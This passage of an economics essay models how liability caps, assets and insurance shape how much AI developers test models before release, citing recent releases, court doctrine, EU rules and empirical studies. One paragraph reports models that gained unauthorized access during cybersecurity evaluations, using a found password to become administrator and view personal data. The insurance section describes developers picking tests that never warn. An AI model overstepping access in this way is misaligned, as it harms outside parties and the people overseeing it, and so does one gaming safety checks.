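More tests confirmed the suspicion, and OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that Astra was at the Critical level. A firm in Poggi and Strulovici's model would abandon a product once it was nearly certain the product was dangerous. OpenAI instead delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. In OpenAI's test set of attempts to get forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. OpenAI then judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

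In the economic model's terms, adding safeguards creates a different product with its own, lower prior, so the developer has to start testing again. A developer may therefore spend the most on testing when it is nearly sure that the original model is dangerous. It then has to test whether the safeguards will hold, rather than whether the model can do damage, and the same cap on liability affects when it stops.

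Astra fits the prediction that suspicion leads to more testing, but it is weak evidence about liability because OpenAI's own framework calls for stronger safeguards at the Critical level, regardless of what a court might later order the company to pay. We also can't tell from this case whether OpenAI collected as much evidence as society would have wanted.

### The risk that remains

Every product the firm launches has a posterior of 0.112 percent, whatever its prior. The extra tests on a more suspect product make up for its higher prior but leave it no safer at launch than any other. Some risk would remain even under society's plan. Morris and Strack show that a tester would need infinite testing, on average, to have any chance of becoming certain.

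With a harm of 1,000, a posterior of 0.112 percent means an expected harm of 1.12 per launch. This exceeds the benefit of 1, so the average launch leaves society worse off, even though the firm has tested the product and profits from launching it. The result is sensitive to the cost of testing, since the expected harm would be below 1 if a nat cost less than about 0.009. Under society's plan, the expected harm would be about 0.01.

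A higher prior does change how many products reach the market. The next table gives the results for the firm, assuming its prior is accurate. The last column compares the outcome for society with what society's own plan would have achieved, after testing costs.

| Prior | Share of all products launched | Share of dangerous products launched | Expected harm per product developed | Society's loss compared with its own plan |
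|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 11% | 1.11 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.0% | 1.01 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 49% | 0.11% | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 90% | 9% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The firm lets through about one in nine dangerous products at a prior of 1 percent, and about one in 900 at a prior of 50 percent. But more products are dangerous at the higher prior, and these two effects cancel out, so the products the firm launches are exactly as risky in both cases. Because it launches only half as many at the higher prior, expected harm falls by half.

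Society therefore loses less at high priors, even though the firm still falls 4.7 nats short. A low cap does little damage when the firm will probably abandon the product anyway, but far more damage when the firm considers the product fairly safe, because nearly all such products reach the market.

### Firms that do not test at all

A firm whose prior is below 0.112 percent launches without testing, even though testing would be worthwhile for society at any prior above 0.001 percent. Between these two values, a change in the firm's prior doesn't affect how much it tests. For example, a firm that raised its prior from 0.01 percent to 0.1 percent would think its product ten times as likely to be dangerous, but would still launch without testing.

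Testing shrinks gradually to zero as the prior falls. At a prior of 0.12 percent, the firm collects less than a tenth of a nat of evidence before launching. Below 0.112 percent, it collects none, so the gap is no longer constant and equals all the evidence society would have required, which is 4.6 nats at a prior of 0.1 percent and 2.3 nats at 0.01 percent.

How much this matters depends on the prior. At a prior of 0.1 percent, an untested launch has an expected harm of 1, which cancels the whole benefit. Society's plan would cost 0.046 in tests and leave an expected net gain of 0.94. At 0.01 percent, an untested launch is worth 0.90 to society, and the tests would raise this only to 0.97.

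The upper limit of this range rises with the cost of testing. If a nat cost 0.1 instead of 0.01, the firm would launch without testing at any prior below about 1.2 percent. The firm with a prior of 1 percent would then do no testing, although the socially optimal amount would still be 4.6 nats. When tests are expensive and its liability is low, a developer may thus skip testing a product it has real doubts about.

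*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a model of companies that deploy AI agents and choose how much to spend on checking their work. Checking becomes less urgent if the agents are better aligned, meaning they more reliably do what their users want. As liability approaches zero, spending on checks falls toward the lowest feasible level. Companies with more agents have more reason to check them because they could face more claims. A liability cap would limit this last effect, since adding agents doesn't increase what a company could owe once its possible claims exceed the cap.

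OpenAI's handling of its "pro" models suggests how a developer might come to skip tests. These products use the same underlying model as a cheaper version but run several attempts at each answer in parallel, which takes more computing power. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the company relied mostly on the safety results of the ordinary reasoning version but tested the pro version separately for biological risk. It said it did so because the extra computing power can improve results on some tests and because the ordinary version was already near the "High" threshold for biological risk, the level below "Critical". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a similar policy of testing the pro version separately where the company judged that the extra computing power could materially change the risk.

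This is what Lemma 1 predicts. The results for the ordinary version served as a prior for the pro version, and OpenAI ran more tests where those results were more worrying. Where they were reassuring, it relied on the evidence it already had when it released the pro version.

That approach depends on the two versions being about equally dangerous. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, criticizes the release of GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. OpenAI published a system card only for the ordinary reasoning version, and Mahajan and the co-author found no public safety tests of the pro version. They had earlier spent $6,000 running its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Pro, on a biology benchmark by mistake, and noticed that it did much better than the ordinary version.

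They acknowledge that OpenAI may have tested GPT-5.4 Pro privately, but they would bet against tests as thorough as those published for the ordinary version. They also think it highly unlikely that the product posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of OpenAI's other safeguards. If the risk was that low, the decision not to test may have been reasonable for society as well as for OpenAI. But a developer with a low cap would skip the tests at a prior of 0.0001 percent, when society would not want them, and also at 0.1 percent, when it would.

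## How much an AI developer can be made to pay

The shortfall formula depends on *l* − π, the most a firm expects to lose from harm minus its profit from the launch. If *l* is everything the firm owns, including its profit from the launch, then *l* − π is the value of the rest of the firm. A developer with a large business besides its new model therefore has more reason to test that model than a start-up with no other assets.

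### What the largest developers could lose

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Shortly before the sale, *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (The Straits Times, 2026) put the company's value at up to $1.02 trillion, while *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) put it at up to $1.4 trillion. Both figures assume a price of $78 a share, the top of the price range. The second is probably higher because it includes shares that the company has promised but not yet issued. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on the first day. At that price, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.3 trillion using the lower share count and $1.7 trillion using the higher one.

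Private investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, and the company plans to list its shares in 2027. The market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, passed $4 trillion in January 2026. Most of Alphabet's income comes from older businesses such as search advertising.

Victims would collect less than these values, which measure what the owners would lose if a court took the whole company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, counts $131 billion on hand before the share sale. Most of the remaining value depends on future profits, which would shrink if a disaster drove customers away. Anthropic has also committed to pay suppliers of computing power $750 billion, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, or roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Fortune reported about $895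 billion in spending commitments from a filing of November 2. In a bankruptcy, lenders with collateral would be paid first, and suppliers with unpaid contracts would compete with the victims for whatever was left.

A developer's incentive to test depends on how much its owners could lose, regardless of who receives the money. But its payment commitments can weaken that incentive too. Mills notes that missing some of the payments could trigger defaults on other contracts. If sales fell far enough for that to happen, the owners would have little left to lose just when they most needed a new model to sell. The most that a developer worth a trillion dollars this year can be made to pay could be much lower next year.

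### What insurers will cover

Anthropic told investors that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may lack the expertise to cover such an incident.

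The few known insurance policies are small. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Eye Using Investor Funds to Settle AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had bought cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Another person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would be a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay authors for copying their books without permission. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover that whole settlement. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money in a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself.

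Insurers are cautious partly because they have little data on past losses, as EconoFact points out, and partly because one faulty model could harm many policyholders at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 related claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Mosaic, a specialist insurer that covers some AI-enhanced software, has refused to cover large language models and calls their outputs a "black box".

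Insurers have also begun to remove AI from the ordinary liability policies of other businesses. These policies used to cover AI losses by default because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the exclusion's definition of generative AI includes any machine-learning system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. A second exclusion applies only to advertising claims, and a third to harm from a firm's products and finished work.

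By April, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed to adopt the ISO forms or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A review of state filings in mid-2026 found 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force across 49 states. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are instead writing AI cover into their policies explicitly, and S&P Global describes a start-up, Testudo, that specializes in AI liability.

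The scarcity of insurance hurts victims more than it weakens the incentive to test, because a developer without insurance can still lose its own assets. The exclusions may also push some claims toward developers. If a factory's insurer refuses to pay for an injury that an AI system helped cause, the injured worker has more reason to sue the system's developer. Some customers have already shifted part of the risk to developers by contract. Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses with no stated maximum, but its assets still limit what those promises are worth.

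### From what a firm owns to what it expects to pay

*l* is an expected payment, so if victims of a dangerous model would win half the time, *l* is only $500 billion for a developer worth $1 trillion. Several features of the law reduce the chance of payment, the amount or both.

In the United States, most victims of an AI accident would have to prove negligence. They would usually need to name a precaution the developer should have taken and show that it would have prevented the harm. This is difficult when nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that careful developers could therefore cause serious harm and owe nothing. He adds that courts tend to ask whether a firm carried out an activity carefully, and seldom whether it should have done it at all. So a developer might escape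 liability for releasing a model that no available safeguard could have made safe.

Victims may also be able to sue under product liability law, but courts have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over the design of its app. Even where a court treats a model as a product, the test in most states is whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, so victims face much the same problem of proof as in a negligence case.

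Victims must also prove causation, which is hard when a user misuses a model. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to plan an attack on a power grid. The victims must show that the attack would not have happened without the developer's wrongdoing, but the criminal might have succeeded with a rival's model or with none. If the criminal ran the model on a private computer, there may be no record of which model was used. The developer can also argue that the crime, not the model, was the legal cause of the harm. Courts sometimes reject this defense if the crime was the risk that the defendant should have guarded against.

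Causation is simpler if a model does the damage without a malicious user, because no outside criminal comes between the developer and the victims. For example, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information.

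Liability does not cover some harms. Most American courts do not let a business recover purely financial losses from a careless stranger, so a shop that lost a week's sales in the blackout would probably get nothing. In most states, damages for a death compensate relatives for what they lost, but not for the value of life to the person who died. Gradual damage, such as a loss of trust in elections, may harm everyone without giving any one person grounds to sue. A catastrophe that destroyed the courts or killed everyone would make it impossible to sue at all.

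A company can also put less than its full wealth at risk. A parent company is not normally liable for a subsidiary's debts, so a developer could release its riskiest model through a subsidiary with few assets. The parent loses this protection if it took part in the wrongdoing or abused the subsidiary's separate status. That exception would often matter in AI, because the parent's staff and computers would probably have trained the model. Victims may also win a judgment against a foreign developer but be unable to collect because its assets are abroad.

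Delay reduces the expected payment further. Dattani (2026) argues in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that courts are slow and poorly equipped for AI cases, and that most cases settle without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Sherwin-Williams had to pay for lead paint about 40 years after it stopped selling it. A firm that discounts the future at 5 percent a year would value a payment due in 40 years at one seventh of its amount.

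Developers can still be held liable despite these obstacles. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, 2024) concludes that existing law already exposes developers to considerable liability, although it is hard to predict how courts will apply that law. OpenAI faces several lawsuits which allege that ChatGPT encouraged users to kill themselves. These claims are far smaller than those a catastrophe would produce, so their outcomes are little evidence of how likely a developer would be to pay for a catastrophe.

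### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, victims would no longer have to prove carelessness. American courts could apply it without new legislation if they classed the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law that many courts follow, such an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

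Both conditions are debatable. Millions of people use chatbots every day, but only a few companies train the most capable models. Developers evaluate models before release partly to find out whether the risk remains high despite reasonable care. Weil argues that courts should apply the doctrine to advanced AI, but expects that some would hesitate.

The main argument for strict liability is that developers know more about their models than any court does. A judge wouldn't have to decide how many tests were enough, and a developer couldn't avoid paying by doing only what its rivals did. Developers would also have a reason to look for precautions that no one has invented yet.

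Opponents of strict liability point out that users are sometimes better placed than developers to prevent harm. A hospital may take less care to work within a model's known limits if it expects the developer to pay. Strict liability may also hold back products that mainly benefit people other than the developer. It removes only the need to prove fault, so victims would still have to show causation, and a bankrupt developer would still be unable to pay.

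To address the last problem, Weil proposes charging developers more for smaller accidents that they can afford. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm and a 20 percent chance of causing a related accident that costs $1 billion. The disaster has an expected cost of $100 billion, but a developer worth $1 trillion expects to pay only $10 billion, because it can't pay more than it is worth. An extra penalty of $450 billion after the smaller accident would add the missing $90 billion to the developer's expected cost, because the developer would have a 20 percent chance of paying it.

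Such a penalty would be 450 times the compensation owed. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. Most states also reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct. Courts would also need a reliable estimate of the probability of a disaster that had not happened. If they overestimated it by a factor of ten, they would set the penalty at $4.5 trillion, ten times the correct amount.

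### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused harm, but need not prove negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

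The rules on evidence could matter a great deal for AI. A victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if the victim shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

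The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay the victim in full when someone else contributed to the harm, such as an intruder who exploited the security flaw that made the product defective. For products made abroad, the victim can usually claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. Contracts cannot exclude this liability. The 1985 law let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more, but the new directive drops that option.

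Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data. Property and data that they use only for work are excluded. The hospital whose records an intruder stole, or a business that lost income in a blackout, would instead have to rely on national law, which often requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

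Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software. A developer that gives away a model's weights could therefore escape liability in some cases, while companies that build the model into their products bear it.

A developer also has a defense for defects that no one could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict it. The standard is objective, so a developer cannot rely on its own ignorance if available methods would have revealed the danger. This gives it a reason to run every test that an expert could later say was available, but less reason to invent new ones, because the defense may cover dangers that only a new method could reveal.

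### American proposals

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue developers in federal court for defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also require foreign developers to appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress.

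In legislative recommendations from March 2026, by contrast, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalizing AI developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. Such a rule could set *l* to zero for misuse under state law while leaving it unchanged for accidents. A developer that cared only about liability would then stop testing whether its model helped criminals, even if it still tested for faults that could injure its customers.

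States have mostly made smaller changes. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Victims must still prove the rest of their case. A 2025 Rhode Island bill went further. If an advanced model did something that would have been wrongful for a human, the bill would have made its developer liable to people harmed who had not used the model, even if the developer had been careful.

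All the measures that widen liability work mainly by raising the chance that a developer pays. None of them gives a developer more assets.

### The gap for a $10 trillion harm

The shortfall formula shows how much the chance of payment and the firm's assets matter. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 trillion of harm and its launch is worth $50 billion to society. The table assumes tests are cheap and counts the launch profit as part of the firm's value.

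| Value of the firm | Profit from the launch | Chance that the firm pays | *l* − π | Shortfall (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 trillion | $50 billion | certain | $3,950 billion | 0.9 |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | certain | $950 billion | 2.3 |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | 1 in 2 | $450 billion | 3.1 |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | 1 in 10 | $50 billion | 5.3 |
| $1 trillion | $50 billion | 1 in 20 | 0 | does not test |
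| $10 billion | $5 billion | certain | $5 billion | 7.6 |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 1 in 2 | 0 | does not test |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | certain | 0 | does not test |

If a nat of evidence costs $10 million, the trillion-dollar firm that is certain to pay launches once the expected harm has fallen to about $105 million. Society would want it to keep testing until the expected harm was $10 million. The firm worth $10 billion launches when the expected harm is still $20 billion, four times its profit. Another $76 million of testing would remove nearly all of that risk.

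A firm therefore tests more as it grows, even if the law stays the same. When *l* − π rises from $5 billion to $950 billion, the firm collects 5.2 more nats of evidence before it launches. The start-up in the last row has no asset except its product, so it does no testing even though it is certain to be held liable.

A high market value can be misleading, however, because π includes everything a firm would lose by not launching. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan relies on using its models to build better ones, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Suppose a trillion-dollar developer would lose $900 billion of its value by withholding its next model. Then *l* − π is only $100 billion, and the shortfall is 4.6 nats instead of 2.3. A company with other sources of income, such as Alphabet, would be less exposed than one that sells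 only AI.

### When the developer is among the victims

A general catastrophe would also hurt the developer, even if no court held it liable. Suppose the world's private wealth is $500 trillion and the $10 trillion of harm is spread evenly across it. Everyone loses 2 percent of their wealth, so a firm worth $1 trillion loses $20 billion. That is less than its $50 billion profit from the launch, so without liability the firm would still not test.

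The direct loss matters most when liability is unlikely, and it adds nothing if a court would take the whole firm anyway. It adds $19 billion to the expected loss of the trillion-dollar firm with a 1 in 20 chance of paying, which is enough to make the firm test but leaves it 6.3 nats short. For the firm worth $10 billion, the direct loss is only $0.2 billion.

Its shareholders might lose much more through their other investments. If they held $20 trillion of other assets, a 2 percent loss would cost them $400 billion, eight times the launch profit. A company run for the benefit of these diversified investors would test even without liability. But managers usually have little reason to consider how their decisions affect shareholders' other investments, and founders with most of their wealth in one company have much less to lose elsewhere.

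Even a selfish developer would have a reason to test a model that could kill everyone, including the people who decide on its release, because no one would survive to enjoy the profit. No one would survive to collect damages either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent, according to Nolan.

Suppose the developer values each life as highly as society does, but counts only the lives of its staff and their families, 10,000 people in all. Society counts 8 billion people, 800,000 times as many, so the developer gathers 13.6 nats less evidence than society would want. If each life is valued at $10 million and a nat of evidence again costs $10 million, the developer would launch once the chance of killing everyone fell to 0.01 percent, which amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The gap would be smaller if the developer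 also cared about people outside this group, and larger if it expected a rival to release an equally dangerous model soon, because holding back would then save fewer lives.

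## Does raising the cap change what firms do?

The shortfall formula predicts that a firm with more to lose will collect more evidence before a launch. The closest empirical evidence comes from students in a laboratory and from drillers and factories in the United States. They chose how much to spend on preventing harm, not on finding out how likely it was, so their behavior tests only part of the theory.

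### An experiment with students

In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) recruited 192 students in Germany to play a firm that might harm someone else. The students first earned their stakes by adding up numbers, and the two lowest scorers in each of the six sessions left. The other 180 each received 40 units of money and made up to ten decisions. Each time, they could pay 1 unit to cut the chance of an accident from 5 percent to 1 percent. An accident wiped out the money of another student in the room.

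A third of the students faced no liability, a third strict liability and a third negligence. For half of each group, the victim could lose 30 units, which the injurer could always repay, and for the other half 50, which the injurer could never fully repay. The table shows the average share of decisions in which students paid for safety.

| Rule | Victim loses 30 | Victim loses 50 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
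| No liability | 47% | 53% | 50% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% | 66% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% | 70% |

Students took more care under either liability rule than under none. The differences between the two rules, and between the two sizes of loss under each, were not statistically significant.

Half of the students' decisions favored safety even without liability, when students who cared only about their own money would never have paid for it. Such students would always have paid under liability, and liability mainly changed the behavior of those who rated themselves as selfish. The small stakes may also have weakened the response to liability. Under strict liability, paying for safety left a student only 3 to 10 euro cents better off on average.

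Students who could not pay in full took as much care as those who could, even though the victim's loss rose by two thirds. This supports the view that people facing liability pay little attention to harm beyond what they can lose. It does not show that a cap on liability does no damage, because the experiment changed the harm much more than the cap. A student could lose 30 units in one group and 35 to 40 in the other. Under strict liability, taking care was worthwhile for anyone with more than 25 units to lose, so theory predicted no difference between the groups.

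The students also knew both accident probabilities exactly, so the experiment can't show whether liability would have led them to investigate a risk they were unsure about.

### Texas drillers who had to buy cover

In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) studied a 2001 Texas law that raised what small oil and gas firms had at stake by requiring them to buy cover for environmental damage they could not pay for themselves. Insurers based premiums on a firm's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019).

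Texas phased in the requirement over a year from March 2002, as each firm renewed its annual license. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't delay by choosing a later one. Boomhower could therefore compare firms that already had cover with similar firms that did not yet need it.

Many small firms closed in the year the requirement took effect. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* reports that 14.9 percent of established firms left the industry that year, up from 9.2 percent the year before. Among the smallest fifth of firms, the share rose from 16.5 to 28.3 percent, while among the largest fifth it stayed at about 7 percent. The smallest four fifths of firms also cut their output by about 5 percent.

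Environmental damage fell as well. The number of unplugged wells abandoned by firms going out of business dropped from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter. Blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. The figures for violations and blowouts compare Texas before and after the law, so other changes may have contributed. But when Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, blowouts still fell by 51 percent.

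Some of this improvement came from better firms replacing bad ones rather than from firms becoming more careful. The American Economic Association notes that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market and production shifted to larger firms that followed the rules. An insurance requirement for AI could similarly reduce risk by forcing out developers that no insurer would accept, even if the remaining developers did no additional testing.

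Large drillers changed little, presumably because most could already pay for the damage they might do. The largest AI developers could not pay for a catastrophe, so in this respect they are more like the small drillers. Insurers can also judge a driller by its history of accidents and violations, but a new AI model has none before its release, so its insurer would have to rely on tests.

### Parent companies that no longer had to pay

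*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studies a change in the opposite direction, when some companies' liability suddenly fell. The American Superfund law of 1980 makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, at an average cost of $43 million. Some federal courts used to make parent companies pay for the sites of insolvent subsidiaries if the parent had been able to control the subsidiary. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting facility itself.

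The ruling gave parent companies new protection in some parts of the country but changed little in others, where courts already followed a narrow rule. Akey and Appel compared plants in the first group of areas with plants in the second that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. Their sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each.

Over the next five years, plants whose parents had gained protection released 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the other plants. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer changes to equipment and production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment didn't change noticeably, so higher production doesn't explain the extra pollution. The effects were strongest where the subsidiary was least able to pay, which is where the parent's protection matters most. Investors seem to have valued the protection,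 since shares in the most exposed parents gained about 1 percent around the Supreme Court hearing.

Of all this evidence, the Bestfoods ruling comes closest to a change in *l* with the harm held fixed, and firms responded as the theory predicts. But the study doesn't show whether they also put less effort into looking for problems. Akey and Appel found no change in operating practices, a category that includes better record keeping and is the closest measure in their data to information gathering. Plants also report their own emissions, so any pollution a plant failed to measure is missing from the data.

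The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* reports a larger association, with 39 percent more toxic emissions for each extra layer in a company's structure. This is weaker evidence about liability, because companies with dirtier operations may create more layers.

### Hazards that move to smaller firms

Raising liability can also encourage large firms to hand dangerous work to small ones. In industries where workers might fall ill years after exposure to a hazard, a small firm may have closed by the time anyone sues, or may have few assets if it is still in business. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, examined such industries and analyzed the entry of small firms into the American economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability law was changing. They later linked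 the legal changes to substantial shifts in how many small corporations entered risky industries.

The data on entry do not show why the small firms appeared. Liability might have raised costs and prices in these industries, which would have allowed new firms to enter even if nobody was trying to avoid damages. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, reached partly different results. Using differences between states and over time, they found that strict liability for pollution made toxic releases rarer and less severe. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown.

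In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) tracked sales of oil and gas wells. The data came from California, Texas, Colorado and Pennsylvania, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Low-earning wells were especially likely to be sold, and to go to companies with lower revenue. After a sale, they produced about as much as comparable wells but were less likely to be plugged.

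An AI developer could do something similar by letting small companies adapt its model and offer the riskiest versions under their own names. None of these studies measures how testing changes when a hazard passes from one company to another. But the formula suggests that testing would get worse, because the small company would have little to lose and might know less about the model than the developer that trained it.

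A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, would close this route by making the companies that train or control the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. Companies that only use the models would not be liable. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. It would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a developer might still avoid this liability by training a dangerous model with fewer.

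Like other forms of strict liability, the bill would not increase a developer's assets. Geistfeld (2026) adds in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could leave potential victims worse off if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the added safety is worth to them.

### Compulsory insurance

If developers had to carry insurance, liability payments could exceed their own assets. The developer in the first example had assets of 10, a launch profit of 5 and a 1 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. Without insurance, it had no reason to test.

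Suppose the law requires the developer to insure the full 1,000, and the insurer sees the test results and charges a premium equal to the expected harm. An untested model would cost 10 to insure, so the developer would not release it. After a clean result, the premium would be 3.36, leaving a profit of 1.64. The chance of a clean result is 89.4 percent, so the test is now worth 1.47 to the developer, the same as it is worth to society.

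The incentive fails if the insurer can tell only that the developer ran some kind of test. A test that never gave a warning would let the developer release every model and keep 1.64 each time, so the developer would prefer it to a useful test even if both cost the same. The insurer would charge 3.36 to cover an expected loss of 10, but it might not notice for a long time, because after covering 50 of these models it would still have a 60 percent chance of never having faced a claim.

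Insurance can also give a developer less reason to test when it suspects danger. Suppose a developer privately puts the chance of danger at 10 percent, while the insurer still assumes 1 percent. The developer expects a clean result 84 percent of the time, so the test is worth only 1.38 to it. More worry reduces the incentive to test, as in Poggi and Strulovici's example of a launch fee, because the premium is due whether or not harm occurs and the insurer pays for any harm. A deductible would leave part of the loss with the developer and so give it more reason to test.

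*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers reduce harm overall. Insured firms tend to take less care, so insurers must prevent more harm than this lack of care causes. They can audit their customers, charge riskier ones more, refuse cover and pay for safety research. But some insurers have cut prices to win business, and some have encouraged customers to treat safety as a box-checking exercise or to hide information. Insurers that behaved this way would reward AI developers for appearing to test their models.

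In the article, Cristian Trout, who is affiliated with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, favors requiring only a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A captive insurer, covering only its owner, would not satisfy the requirement. A single insurer would not have to relax its checks to keep customers, and it could compare different developers' tests. But in a mutual, the developers would own the company that judged their tests, and its staff would still have to price disasters that have never happened.

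The amount of cover matters as well as the quality of the checks. For the $10 trillion harm in the previous section, requiring developers to carry $10 billion of accurately priced cover would raise *l* − π by only about 1 percent for the trillion-dollar developer that is certain to pay, so it would collect just 0.01 nats more evidence. As in Texas, the smallest firms would change the most. The same cover would persuade a start-up with no asset except its product to begin testing, although the start-up would still collect 6.9 nats too little evidence.

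### A government insurer

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure disasters that private insurers cannot. Developers would have to join if they trained models with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would pay a fee for each training run, based on how much harm various disasters would do and how likely each one was. A government agency would estimate the harm, and the probabilities would come from a survey of experts, including the developers themselves.

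Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. Trout would therefore reward survey answers using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which gives high scores to answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Experts get the best expected score by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same and have nothing else to gain by lying. Because developers do have something else to gain, Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Most respondents would be independent experts, and developers that colluded would face heavy fines.

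Developers would pay the fee in advance, so it could cover even a disaster that left no court or government to collect damages. But it might do little to encourage testing before release. In Trout's outline, developers pay for each training run, and the fee scale stays fixed until the next survey, perhaps for a year. Another month of testing a finished model would not lower the fee for that model. It might lower the fee for a later one if the results impressed the experts, but that would encourage developers to choose tests that look good to outsiders over tests that might reveal something alarming.

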